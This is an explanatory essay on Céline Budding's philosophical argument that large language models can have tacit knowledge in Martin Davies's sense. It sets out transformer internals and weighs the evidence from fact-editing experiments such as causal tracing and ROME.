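# Céline Budding on tacit knowledge in language models and what mechanistic interpretability can show

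## Céline Budding's work and the question it asks

Céline Budding is a philosopher of artificial intelligence who studies what large language models learn from text and how to explain what they do. A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text; ChatGPT runs on one. Budding received her doctorate from Eindhoven University of Technology in November 2025. Her dissertation applies an older philosophical debate about whether neural networks can know rules to LLMs.

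A language model given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" will continue with "Paris". How could anyone tell whether the model knows where the tower is? The completion alone is weak evidence, because a network that had memorised only this string of words would produce "Paris" just as reliably as one that connects the tower with the city however the question is phrased.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. In the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of the term, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when the rule is not written out anywhere in the system but corresponds to inner causes that guide its behaviour. Researchers can look for such causes by altering a model's internals and checking which answers change together. Budding finds the evidence from one such experiment compelling but preliminary.

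### From brain scans to language models

Budding came to this question from brain imaging. Budding's CV lists a bachelor's degree in liberal arts and sciences from University College Roosevelt in Middelburg (2015 to 2018), with a thesis on classifying MRI scans, and a master's in computational neuroscience at the Bernstein Center in Berlin, which ended in May 2021. The master's thesis tested interpretability methods on brain scans with synthetic lesions. It led to a paper on a problem that returns in Budding's work on language.

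When a network sorts medical images into healthy and diseased, a doctor will want to know which parts of the image led to the decision. Saliency methods produce a heatmap that colours each pixel by how much it mattered to the network's output, but normally nobody has the correct heatmap to compare it with. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) solved this by creating images with artificial lesions. They used slices of real brain MRI and a computer-generated texture called Perlin noise as backgrounds, and added two circular lesions, ten pixels across, to the images in one class only. After training, their networks correctly sorted about 98 per cent of unseen images on the noise background and 94 per cent on the MRI background. Only the lesions separated the two classes, so the networks must have been relying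 on them, and a good heatmap should highlight only the lesions.

Eight saliency methods gave very different results. Guided Backprop, DeConvNet and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background. The simple gradient method scored fairly well on both backgrounds but also marked lesions in images that had none. Changing only the background improved the results of some methods and worsened those of others. The study, which Budding and colleagues presented as a poster at the workshop *Medical Imaging meets NeurIPS*, was small and tested a single network design, with almost every method at its default settings. Still, a plausible-looking explanation of a network can evidently be wrong even when the network is right.

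Nobody planted the fact about the Eiffel Tower in a language model, so there is no known answer of this kind to check an explanation against. In later work, Budding looks for another check in interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's activations or weights that show what depends on them.

Budding had not planned to do a doctorate. After a technical master's spent programming, she was "pretty much done with it", she told Cursor, the Eindhoven university news site, in *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?* (November 2025). A project about explaining existing models instead of building another one changed her mind. She started it in August 2021 under the philosophers Carlos Zednik and Vincent Müller and received her doctorate on 26 November 2025.

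Alongside work in philosophy, Budding joined the AI committee of NEN, the Dutch standards institute, in March 2023 and took part in Joint Working Group 5, an international group that writes standards for evaluating language-processing systems. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the group as responsible for a planned standard on how to choose, apply and interpret such evaluations. Budding's dissertation is also, more or less, about what one can conclude from a good score.

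Budding is now an AI governance consultant at the Rijks ICT Gilde, an IT organisation of the Dutch government, according to 4TU.Ethics and Technology, a network of ethics researchers at the Dutch technical universities. Budding told Cursor that the job is to help organisations use AI responsibly and comply with rules such as the EU's AI Act. Many descriptions that still place Budding at Eindhoven are out of date, as is Budding's own homepage, which lists "PhD candidate".

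The main works, in order:

- June 2023: "Tacit knowledge and how-explanations for large language models", a talk in Pittsburgh.
- September 2023: Budding and Zednik (2023), *Toward Cognitive Models in Explainable AI*, a talk in Belgrade.
- December 2023: a talk in Erlangen on tacit knowledge, which appears in PT-AI's *Programme* (2023) under the title of the later article.
- 2024: Budding and Zednik (2024), *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, a paper for the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society.
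- April 2025: Budding (2025), *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, an article in the journal *Philosophy of Science*.
- November 2025: Budding, *What do language models know when they know language?*, the dissertation.

### What happens to a prompt inside the model

Judging whether anything inside an LLM counts as knowledge requires a rough idea of what the model contains. An LLM is a network of units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units act on one another. During training, a program gives the model stretches of text rather than rules of grammar or a list of facts. The program has the model predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the actual continuation, and adjusts the weights to make that continuation slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights are fixed and the model is ready to receive a prompt.

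Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Text such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" is first split into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single letters or punctuation marks. Strictly speaking, the model predicts the next token. Budding says "word" for simplicity, and the difference matters little to the argument.

Next, the embedding layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it in the network. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "Paris" ends up nearer to "Berlin" than to "teaspoon". The idea behind this is the distributional hypothesis from 1950s linguistics, that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The embedding layer gives "Tower" the same vector whether the word before it was "Eiffel" or "Water", and only the layers above it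 add information about context. Budding uses "word embedding" more broadly, to include vectors that already carry this information.

The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, each with an attention layer and a fully connected layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the sentence. For each position *i* it computes a weight *a*<sub>ij</sub> for every word *j* up to and including that position, and the weights add up to 1. If *v*<sub>j</sub> is the vector that word *j* contributes, position *i* takes in

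Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>,

a weighted average of what stands at and before it. That is how the vector at "Tower" comes to reflect "Eiffel", and how the vector at the final "in" comes to reflect both. In models of the GPT type, information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at "Tower" holds nothing about the words "is in" that follow.

The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector *x* by a large table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function *f* to the result, multiplies by a second table and adds the outcome back to what was there. Leaving out some details, the new vector is

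*x* + *W*<sub>2</sub> *f*(*W*<sub>1</sub> *x*).

Some researchers think these layers store facts, so that a pattern representing the Eiffel Tower goes in and information about Paris comes out. The fact-editing experiments Budding relies on are based on this idea.

Each block repeats the two operations. After the last block, the output layer turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" is the most likely. To write a longer text, the program adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again.

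### Why access to the weights does not make a model readable

Whatever connects the Eiffel Tower with Paris is in the model's weights, and no step in that sequence uses a list of landmarks and cities. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out every weight, but they would learn almost nothing from the printout.

This is what philosophers mean when they call such systems opaque. Budding and Zednik describe opacity as difficulty in knowing what the systems do, why they do it and how they work. The systems are opaque partly because they are so large and partly because their representations are distributed. A network typically spreads one piece of information over many units, and each unit helps represent many different things. A programmer who inspects a single unit or weight therefore cannot expect to find a single rule or fact there.

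Good performance does not make up for this. Budding illustrates the point with a case from Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, who examined an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly and found that it relied on a watermark to do so. All the horse pictures in its training set happened to carry one. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test scores had not revealed the problem. Budding has a similar worry about text. A model that learns from its training data that doctors wear white coats and carry stethoscopes may also learn that doctors are men, and someone who wants to correct this would like to know where in the model to intervene.

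Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods to reduce opacity by showing what AI systems do, why, and how they work. The heatmaps from Berlin belong to this field. Mechanistic interpretability is a more ambitious branch, which explains a network's behaviour by finding the inner parts and operations that produce it. Budding and Zednik describe it as studying a network's internal parameters to determine the algorithm the network has learned.

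For the Eiffel Tower prompt, a heatmap over the words might show that "Eiffel" mattered more to the answer than "is". A mechanistic explanation would have to identify which layers, at which positions, bring "Paris" into the calculation, and whether the same ones do so when the prompt is "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". Budding needs a mechanistic explanation because attributing tacit knowledge to a model involves a claim about a shared inner cause, and a ranking of input words doesn't identify that cause.

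### Between "stochastic parrots" and the hype

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned of the dangers of "stochastic parrots", models that put likely words together without any grasp of meaning, and sceptics took up the phrase. Many others call the same models smart or intelligent. In the interview with Cursor, Budding warns against the hype but does not side with the parrot view either. She says researchers should justify their claims before they "start putting labels on anything".

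Budding says what would count as an answer. Suppose a model predicts that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers alter it so that it places Paris in Italy, then ask it about the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. If the model now places these in Italy too, it has connected them with Paris, and "you might argue it has some form of knowledge". If only the sentence the researchers set out to change is different, the model was probably handling each question about Paris separately.

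This test is demanding, and in one respect it requires more than tacit knowledge of a single fact. A model could give the new answer to every rewording of "Where is Paris?" and still say the Louvre is in France, because getting the Louvre's new location right also requires knowing that the Louvre is in Paris and drawing an inference from the two facts.

The test also explains why Budding is not persuaded by the usual arguments on either side. Enthusiasts tend to cite performance, but impressive answers are compatible with quite different inner workings, and in a talk for Umeå University's *#frAIday* (2024) Budding argued that nobody should attribute knowledge from behaviour alone. Sceptics often reply that a model merely predicts the next word, which describes the training task but leaves open what the network had to develop internally to do it well. In the abstract for the Erlangen talk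 (in PT-AI's *Presentations B Abstracts*), Budding borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance, what a speaker produces, and competence, the underlying ability. The dispute about parrots concerns competence, so the evidence has to come from the processing between input and output.

Even a clear pass would not refute everything the sceptics hold. The charge that models are parrots has two parts. One is that models repeat word patterns without connecting them, which an intervention can test. The other, which Bender and Alexander Koller had already made in 2020, is that a system trained on text alone cannot connect words to what they are about. A model might process every sentence about the Eiffel Tower through the same mechanism and still have nothing that ties those sentences to an iron tower in Paris. Budding acknowledged to Cursor that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge,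 concerned with whether a model can recognise that certain things are equivalent and treat them accordingly.

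## Can a neural network have tacit knowledge? Davies's objection and Budding's reply

Martin Davies set out his account in the 1990 article "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks". "Connectionist" was then the usual word for AI built from neural networks rather than from rules that programmers wrote by hand. Davies wanted a sense in which a network could know a rule without storing it anywhere, but he argued that networks of the usual kind don't know rules even in this sense. Budding accepts most of his account but rejects that conclusion for LLMs.

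### Three grades of knowing a rule

The strongest grade is explicit knowledge. Unlike a neural network, Cyc, an expert system from the 1980s, works from a database of statements that people entered. If such a system holds the statement "Paris is the capital of France" and a user asks for the capital of France, it finds the statement and returns "Paris". The stored statement causes the answer, and a programmer with enough access could read it in the database.

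Mere conformity to a rule is the weakest grade, and it is very easy to achieve. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but it may fit equally well the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule fits its behaviour, but not how it produces that behaviour. In 1981 Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every remark in a giant database of possible exchanges. Its behaviour would fit whatever rules human speakers follow.

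Tacit knowledge lies between these two, and the idea had been challenged before anyone applied it to networks. Noam Chomsky proposed in 1965 that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules they cannot state. W. V. Quine replied in 1970 that many different sets of rules will fit what a speaker says. A defender of tacit knowledge must then explain what makes one set the rules that guide the speaker, if the speaker has none of them explicitly in mind.

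Suppose a network correctly completes 100 prompts about four landmarks, with 25 phrasings for each. Four rules, one for each landmark, describe this behaviour, but so do 100 rules, one for each prompt. Watching the network complete these prompts, however many times, gives us no reason to prefer the shorter list.

Budding, drawing on work by Davies and Gareth Evans in the 1980s, answers by looking at causes. Two networks can behave identically, but altering one mechanism should change 25 answers in a network that has one mechanism for each landmark, and only one answer in a network that handles every prompt separately. How cleanly anyone can do this in a real model is a separate question. Part of Quine's worry also remains in principle, because finding a single mechanism does not settle how to describe it. "Prompts about the Eiffel Tower" and "prompts about the tallest tower in Paris" may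 describe the same mechanism equally well.

### What Davies requires

Davies sets three constraints, which Budding explains with a toy network that can output only "Paris" or "Berlin". Its inputs are variously phrased sentences about landmarks such as the Brandenburg Gate, the Sacré Coeur and the Eiffel Tower, each stopping just before the city's name. The network completes them all correctly.

*Semantic description* requires that the inputs and outputs represent something. Neither Davies nor Budding spells out what this takes, but Budding thinks it reasonable to include word sequences because words conventionally refer to things. On this reading, any program that prints English meets the constraint, since its readers supply the meaning. The constraint is useful mainly for grouping inputs by what they represent. Prompts about the Eiffel Tower belong together, however they are worded, because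 they concern the same fact.

*Causal systematicity* is the main constraint. When a group of inputs and outputs shares a pattern, Davies asks whether some part of the system "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". In the toy network, one process should produce "Paris" for all the Eiffel Tower prompts, and another should produce "Berlin" for all the Brandenburg Gate prompts. The Sacré Coeur is also in Paris, but that is a different fact, so under Budding's pattern it needs its own process. A network that has memorised each prompt with its answer has no such common factors, even if it never makes a mistake.

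No LLM purely memorises. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite evidence that models produce text absent from their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited. But a model could still fall between having one mechanism per fact and one per sentence. For example, it might use one mechanism for prompts of the form "X is located in" and another for "To see X, I need to go to". Davies's definition can accommodate this, because a process is systematic only relative to some pattern. This model would be systematic relative to each phrasing but not relative to the fact.

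*Syntactic structure*, which here has nothing to do with grammar, connects the other two. Inputs that are alike in meaning must share a physical property that determines how the network processes them. In the toy network, this could be a unit that is active, or a pattern of activation that occurs, whenever the prompt concerns the Eiffel Tower. Without such a property, nothing would ensure that a new prompt about the tower triggers the right mechanism.

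### Davies's objection

In a program that works on symbols, "coffee" is the same symbol in every sentence, so a rule about coffee can apply wherever that symbol appears. In a network with distributed representation, coffee is a pattern of activation across many units, and the pattern varies with context, so it differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Davies takes this point from Paul Smolensky, who in 1988 called it the dimension shift.

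The patterns need not all share an active unit. In a network with three units, for example, coffee might produce the patterns 110, 011 and 101 in three different contexts, where 1 means that a unit is active. Any two of these patterns share an active unit, but no unit is active in all three, so no single unit stands for coffee.

Davies argues that if the coffee inputs share no property, different inputs may set off different processes. The answers about coffee would then have no single cause, so the network would lack causal systematicity and therefore tacit knowledge. More training would not obviously help, because the variation comes from how such networks represent anything.

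### Closeness instead of identity

Budding replies that Davies's constraint is stronger than tacit knowledge requires. Transformers have specialised layers, whereas older networks mostly repeated one kind of layer. The embedding layer gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings, so Budding calls it a kind of "semantic categorizer". Inputs that lie close together tend to go through similar processing, so a shared mechanism can handle all of them even though no two are identical. Budding's weakened constraint requires that inputs with similar meanings fall in nearby regions of the vector space, and that this leads the network to process them through a shared mechanism. Budding concedes that it is difficult to confirm that the processing is the same.

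The three-unit network shows that the idea is sound. A further unit could sum the three activations and switch on when the total reaches 2. This single mechanism would respond to all three coffee patterns (110, 011 and 101), even though none of the original three units is active in all of them, and it would stay off when only one unit is active.

Davies could answer that the patterns do share a property, a total of 2. He would be right, but his objection to networks would lose much of its force, because any network might have a property like this. How much counts as a "property" was already in dispute in the 1990s. Davies had concluded that systematic processing requires input states belonging to a language of thought, an inner code structured like sentences. In *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998), Schröder argued that Davies's notion of a syntactic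 property was too weak to support that conclusion. Schröder also complained that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. That seems wrong for a network that treats similar inputs similarly, which is a good reason to want a less demanding constraint.

It is less clear that the reply depends on anything new in transformers. Davies's own coffee patterns differ only somewhat between contexts, so they are already close to one another. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) had already proposed clusters of activation patterns as the syntax of much simpler networks, and held that representations with the same content must be physically similar. Shea added that a useful description of a network's syntax must map onto the causal processes inside it, so grouping patterns because they lie near one another is not enough.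 Budding's version needs this condition too.

### Where the closeness would have to be

If "embedding layer" is meant literally, it is the wrong place to look. That layer ignores context, so the dimension shift has not happened yet and the identical property Davies requires is easy to find. But it is a property of the token, not of what the sentence is about, since "Paris" gets the same vector in a sentence about France and in one about Paris, Texas.

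The embedding layer turns "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a list of vectors, one for each token, rather than a single point. None of these vectors represents the Eiffel Tower. The vector at "Tower" can stand for that tower in particular only after attention has carried information to it from "Eiffel". If prompts about the Eiffel Tower do lie close together in the relevant sense, they do so at this later vector, some way into the stack of transformer blocks. The fact-editing experiments also intervene at the last token of the name, in a middle layer.

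Budding can accept this, since she uses "word embedding" to include vectors that already carry context, but her reply has to change. The embedding layer cannot be the categoriser on its own, and the early blocks must do much of the recognising. The network then computes the shared property rather than receiving it in the input, and whether it does so for every way of mentioning the tower is an empirical question. For example, "The tower built for the 1889 World's Fair stands in" contains neither "Eiffel" nor "Paris", and the design of a transformer does not guarantee that this prompt's representation will be close to those of the other prompts.

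The inputs also have to be similar in the right respect. "Paris" and "Berlin" have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, but the toy network must keep them apart. Similar wording can also mislead. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, repeat an example from Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat into a box with a nuclear isotope and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent. The prompt closely resembles Schrödinger's thought experiment, except that the cat is already dead. GPT-4o is an old model, and one wrong answer does not show how it processed the prompt. Still, a network could satisfy "similar inputs get similar processing" while grouping its inputs by familiar phrasing instead of by meaning.

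### One set of results for two constraints

Budding supports the weakened constraint mainly with the fact-editing experiments, in which a changed answer carries over to paraphrases of the original prompt. Budding then uses the same results as the main evidence for causal systematicity, which looks like counting one piece of evidence twice.

The problem is less serious than that, because Davies himself holds that causal systematicity requires syntactic structure. If the edits reveal a common cause, then by his reasoning the prompts must share some property that triggers it. But the edits cannot show that this property is closeness in a vector space, because any other shared property that triggered the same cause would produce the same result.

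Budding does cite separate evidence, from studies that found similarities of colour and word meaning reflected in a model's vectors. These studies support half of the constraint, that inputs with similar meanings lie near each other, but they don't show whether the model uses this nearness. Millière and Buckner note that finding information in a model's activations is only correlational evidence, and they describe research on grammar that went further. Erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it must have been using that information.

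A similar experiment on landmarks could shift the vector at "Tower" by measured amounts and record where the answer stops being "Paris", and whether the same parts of the network produce the answer up to that point. Budding's article reports no such experiment. Her reply therefore blocks Davies's argument that distributed networks *cannot* have tacit knowledge, but her evidence that LLMs meet even the weakened constraint comes almost entirely from the editing results.

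### Is it knowledge?

An LLM that meets all three constraints may still not have knowledge in the traditional philosophical sense, which is something like justified true belief. Knowing the capital of France, for example, seems to require some concept of France and of what a capital is, whereas a speaker can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to state it. Evans and Davies also noted that tacit states hardly look like beliefs, because people are often unaware of them and they serve a narrow purpose such as forming sentences, while a belief can influence almost anything a person does. Budding acknowledges these differences but sets them aside. She keeps the word "knowledge" because Davies and the AI literature use it, and defends only the claim about causes.

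That is a reasonable way to limit an article, but the word "knowledge" is still a problem, because none of the three constraints requires the rule to be true. A network that uses one mechanism to answer "Rome" whenever it is asked where the Eiffel Tower is meets them as well as one that answers "Paris". If a model has learned that doctors are men, and a single internal cause produces that assumption in every relevant context, it tacitly "knows" something false. This hardly mattered in Chomsky's case, since a speaker's grammatical rules are not claims about the world that could turn out to be false. "Tacit rule" would be a more accurate name for what Budding defends.

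Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed criteria for the related notion of belief. They propose that, to count as belief-like, an internal state of an LLM should be accurate, coherent with the model's other such states, uniform across subject matters, and used when the model produces its output. Davies's common cause guarantees only the last of these. The state need not be accurate or coherent with the others, and a model could have a common cause for landmarks but not for chemistry.

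Budding also distinguishes two senses of "tacit". In the epistemic sense, knowledge is tacit if an observer has to do a lot of interpretive work to find it. In the metaphysical sense, it is tacit only if nobody could describe the inner causes in meaningful terms, even in principle. A network's rule for matching verbs to subjects might take special tools to find but be fully describable once found. It would then be tacit in the epistemic sense and explicit in the metaphysical one. The same would be true of any fact that researchers located and described, so the best possible evidence that a model has knowledge would also show that the knowledge is not metaphysically tacit. Budding adds that what counts as describable depends partly on the observer's vocabulary, and focuses on whether researchers can find the causes.

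That is probably the right choice for explaining AI systems. An engineer who wants to remove the assumption about doctors needs to know whether it has one cause or hundreds, but doesn't need to define knowledge. Nardi Lam argued in 2022 that explainable AI should aim to identify and describe tacit knowledge. Budding points out that Lam did not show that neural networks can have such knowledge, and Budding's article tries to show that they can.

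The epistemic sense makes it easy to mistake whatever is hard to read in a network for tacit knowledge. Thalmann (2026) warns against this in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a master's thesis from Vienna, arguing that opacity is a technical fact about access and that calling it tacit knowledge only renames what nobody has explained. Budding's account avoids this mistake because it requires causal systematicity. A huge table of memorised answers in scrambled form would be thoroughly opaque but would not meet that requirement. Thalmann, however, would want more than a common cause, such as embodied skill or a place in a practice whose members take responsibility for their errors and correct them, and concludes that the knower is mainly the human practice around the network. The thesis does not discuss Budding's account directly, and its bibliography lists neither Budding nor Davies.

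Collins and Thorne, a sociologist and a computer scientist, also define tacit knowledge in social terms, as what people pick up by living and talking with others who have it. Their example is an early gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept a crucial lead short, and they could succeed without knowing why its length mattered. Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack tacit knowledge in this sense, because they learn from written text and take no part in such conversations.

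They tested the idea in April 2025 with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning a car. Collins and Thorne set the game after the apocalypse. All 20 models they asked recommended switching. All ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. The contrast is striking but slightly favours the humans, because Collins and Thorne had discarded four other replies, two for giving no reasons. The models are also several generations old. Collins and Thorne expected later ones to cope, and said in advance that this would show only that people had written about the puzzle in the meantime. On those terms, a model's success on a published puzzle can never count against their idea, so a fair test would need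 a new puzzle every time.

They do allow that a model might one day sit in on experts' conversations and learn from them. Even then, their account would differ from Davies's, because it is about how someone acquires an ability, while his is about what produces the behaviour once they have it. A mechanism can meet Davies's constraints whether it came from conversation, from text or from an engineer who changed the weights by hand.

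## Does editing a fact show that a model knows it?

Most of Budding's evidence for shared mechanisms comes from experiments that Meng, Bau and colleagues reported in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They looked for the part of a model that matters when it recalls a fact, then changed the weights there and checked which answers changed. The models are old, but Budding's argument from these experiments would apply to any model.

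### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs one prompt through the model three times. In the first run the model gets "The Space Needle is in downtown" and answers "Seattle", while the researchers record all its activations. Before the second run they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". This destroys much of the information about which building the prompt concerns, and the model will probably answer wrongly. The third run uses the same noisy embeddings, except that at one position and one layer the researchers put back the vector they recorded in the first run. The effect of that vector is

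P("Seattle" with noise and the vector restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

If the difference is large, the vector carries information that matters for the answer.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that the model GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. This effect was a new finding, while the strong effects they also found at the end of the prompt were expected because the model produces its answer there.

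At that position the MLP layers mattered more than the attention layers (6.6 points against 1.6). But to get these figures the researchers had to restore about ten neighbouring layers at once, since restoring a single MLP layer did almost nothing. There were also exceptions, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the important token was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last one.

### MLP layers as memories

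Why would facts be in the MLP layers? Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had proposed that these layers work like a memory made of keys and values. Leaving out constants, what such a layer adds to the vector *x* is

Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*(*x* · *k*<sub>i</sub>) *v*<sub>i</sub>.

Each key *k*<sub>i</sub> comes from the first of the layer's two weight tables and responds to some pattern in the text. The better the input matches that pattern, the more of the corresponding value *v*<sub>i</sub>, from the second table, goes into the output.

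Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often just a shared last word, while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to topics such as television shows. The values in the upper layers also favoured words likely to come next.

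A single key-value pair does not amount to a stored fact. A typical input activated hundreds of these pairs in each layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. Meng and colleagues therefore treated the second table as one memory, whose key is the whole pattern of activation inside the layer. Researchers still use the key-value picture, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

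### How ROME changes a fact

ROME (rank-one model editing) tests this picture. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the method first computes a key, *k*<sub>new</sub>, for the tower. It places short random texts before the name, runs them through the model, and averages the activations inside one MLP layer at "Tower". It then searches for a value, *v*<sub>new</sub>, that would make the model answer "Rome" if the layer produced it at that position. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes it as a tower.

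Finally, ROME replaces the second weight table *W* with

*W*<sub>edited</sub> = *W* + *Λ* (*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)<sup>T</sup>, where *Λ* = (*v*<sub>new</sub> − *W k*<sub>new</sub>) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *k*<sub>new</sub>).

Here *C* describes how keys usually vary, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. The numerator of *Λ* is the output they want minus the output the layer now gives. Multiplying the edited table by *k*<sub>new</sub> gives exactly *v*<sub>new</sub>. For any other key *k*, the output changes by *Λ* times the number (*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*k*, which should be small for keys unlike the tower's. The edit is "rank-one" because the added table is one column multiplied by one row.

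An edit at "Tower" necessarily reaches some other prompts, because later words cannot affect the vector there. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" produce the same key at that position, so the edit reaches both. The experiment can still show whether the later layers turn the new value into "Rome" for both wordings, and whether the edit works when other text comes before the name.

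### From changed answers to a shared cause

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to ten differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower and to ten prompts about other sights in Paris. Researchers then use one of the tower prompts to edit the model so that it answers "Rome". If a single mechanism handles the tower's location, all ten tower answers should change and the other ten should stay the same. If the model has memorised each prompt separately, only the answer to the prompt used for the edit should change. A crude edit that makes "Rome" more likely everywhere would change all twenty answers.

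Budding argues that the results of Meng and colleagues largely fit the prediction for a shared mechanism. They tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements, using 7,500 for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion). Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same measure for rewordings of the prompt used in the edit. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as other sights in Paris, for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one.

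| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Budding names only GPT-J, but Meng and colleagues did most of their work on GPT-2 XL. They also ran causal tracing, though not these editing tests, on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and two smaller versions of GPT-2, and found broadly similar patterns.

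With ROME, the model's answers to nine or ten out of ten paraphrases would change. Specificity after the edits was 75.4, less than three points below the unedited model's 78.1. Budding compares specificity with a perfect 100 per cent, and could have claimed more here than she does.

The paraphrase score is generous, though, because an edit passes whenever the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer led by 97.9 percentage points on the prompts used for the edits, but by only 62.7 on paraphrases. The two fine-tuning rows, where researchers trained one layer on the new statement, also show that the pattern depends on the editing method. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move, left about half the paraphrases unchanged in the same model. These results don't refute Budding, since an edit can miss an existing shared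 mechanism, but they do mean that we can't infer the model's structure from the scores alone.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, tracing pointed to the middle layers and edits there generalised best. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit to that fact should work best at the layer tracing identifies. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for individual facts by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and using ROME to edit each one at nine different layers.

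The tracing effect did not predict how well an edit worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

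Those figures cover only the prompt used for the edit, whereas Budding's argument depends on results for paraphrases. Tracing was little help with paraphrases either. The choice of layer alone explained 27.9 per cent of the variance in paraphrase scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 30.3 per cent.

Budding replies that a fact may be spread over several layers, and that networks often do the same job in more than one place, so tracing may find only part of the common cause. This is a fair defence of tacit knowledge, because Davies never required the cause to be in one layer. The reply also fits the finding that restoring a single MLP layer did almost nothing. It is less convincing as an explanation of the mismatch between tracing and editing, because Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing still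 did not predict where an edit would work.

### Changing an old fact or writing over it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer may override information that the model gathers at other layers. If so, a successful edit is weaker evidence about the original fact than it seems.

A ROME edit that carries over to every paraphrase shows that the prompts share a route along which a new fact can travel. It doesn't show whether the old answer had a single source. Similarly, ten clerks in an office might answer letters about the Eiffel Tower, each from their own notes, with every letter passing through the front desk first. If someone at the desk staples a slip reading "moved to Rome" to each letter, all ten clerks will answer "Rome", even though their earlier answers came from separate notes.

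Some evidence suggests that the old fact can survive an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports decoding the original answer far more often than the new one from several attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) in a version of Qwen2.5-14B edited with ROME. The edit is also a recognisable addition to the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses its rank-one form to identify the edited layer.

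Disabling part of a model would be better evidence than inserting a new fact. If switching off one component made "Paris" less likely for every wording without affecting other facts, that component must have been contributing to the original answers. Damai Dai and colleagues tried this in 2022 by suppressing a few "knowledge neurons" for each fact, and the right answer became less probable. But Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that edits of this kind mostly shift probabilities and have little effect on which answer the model gives.

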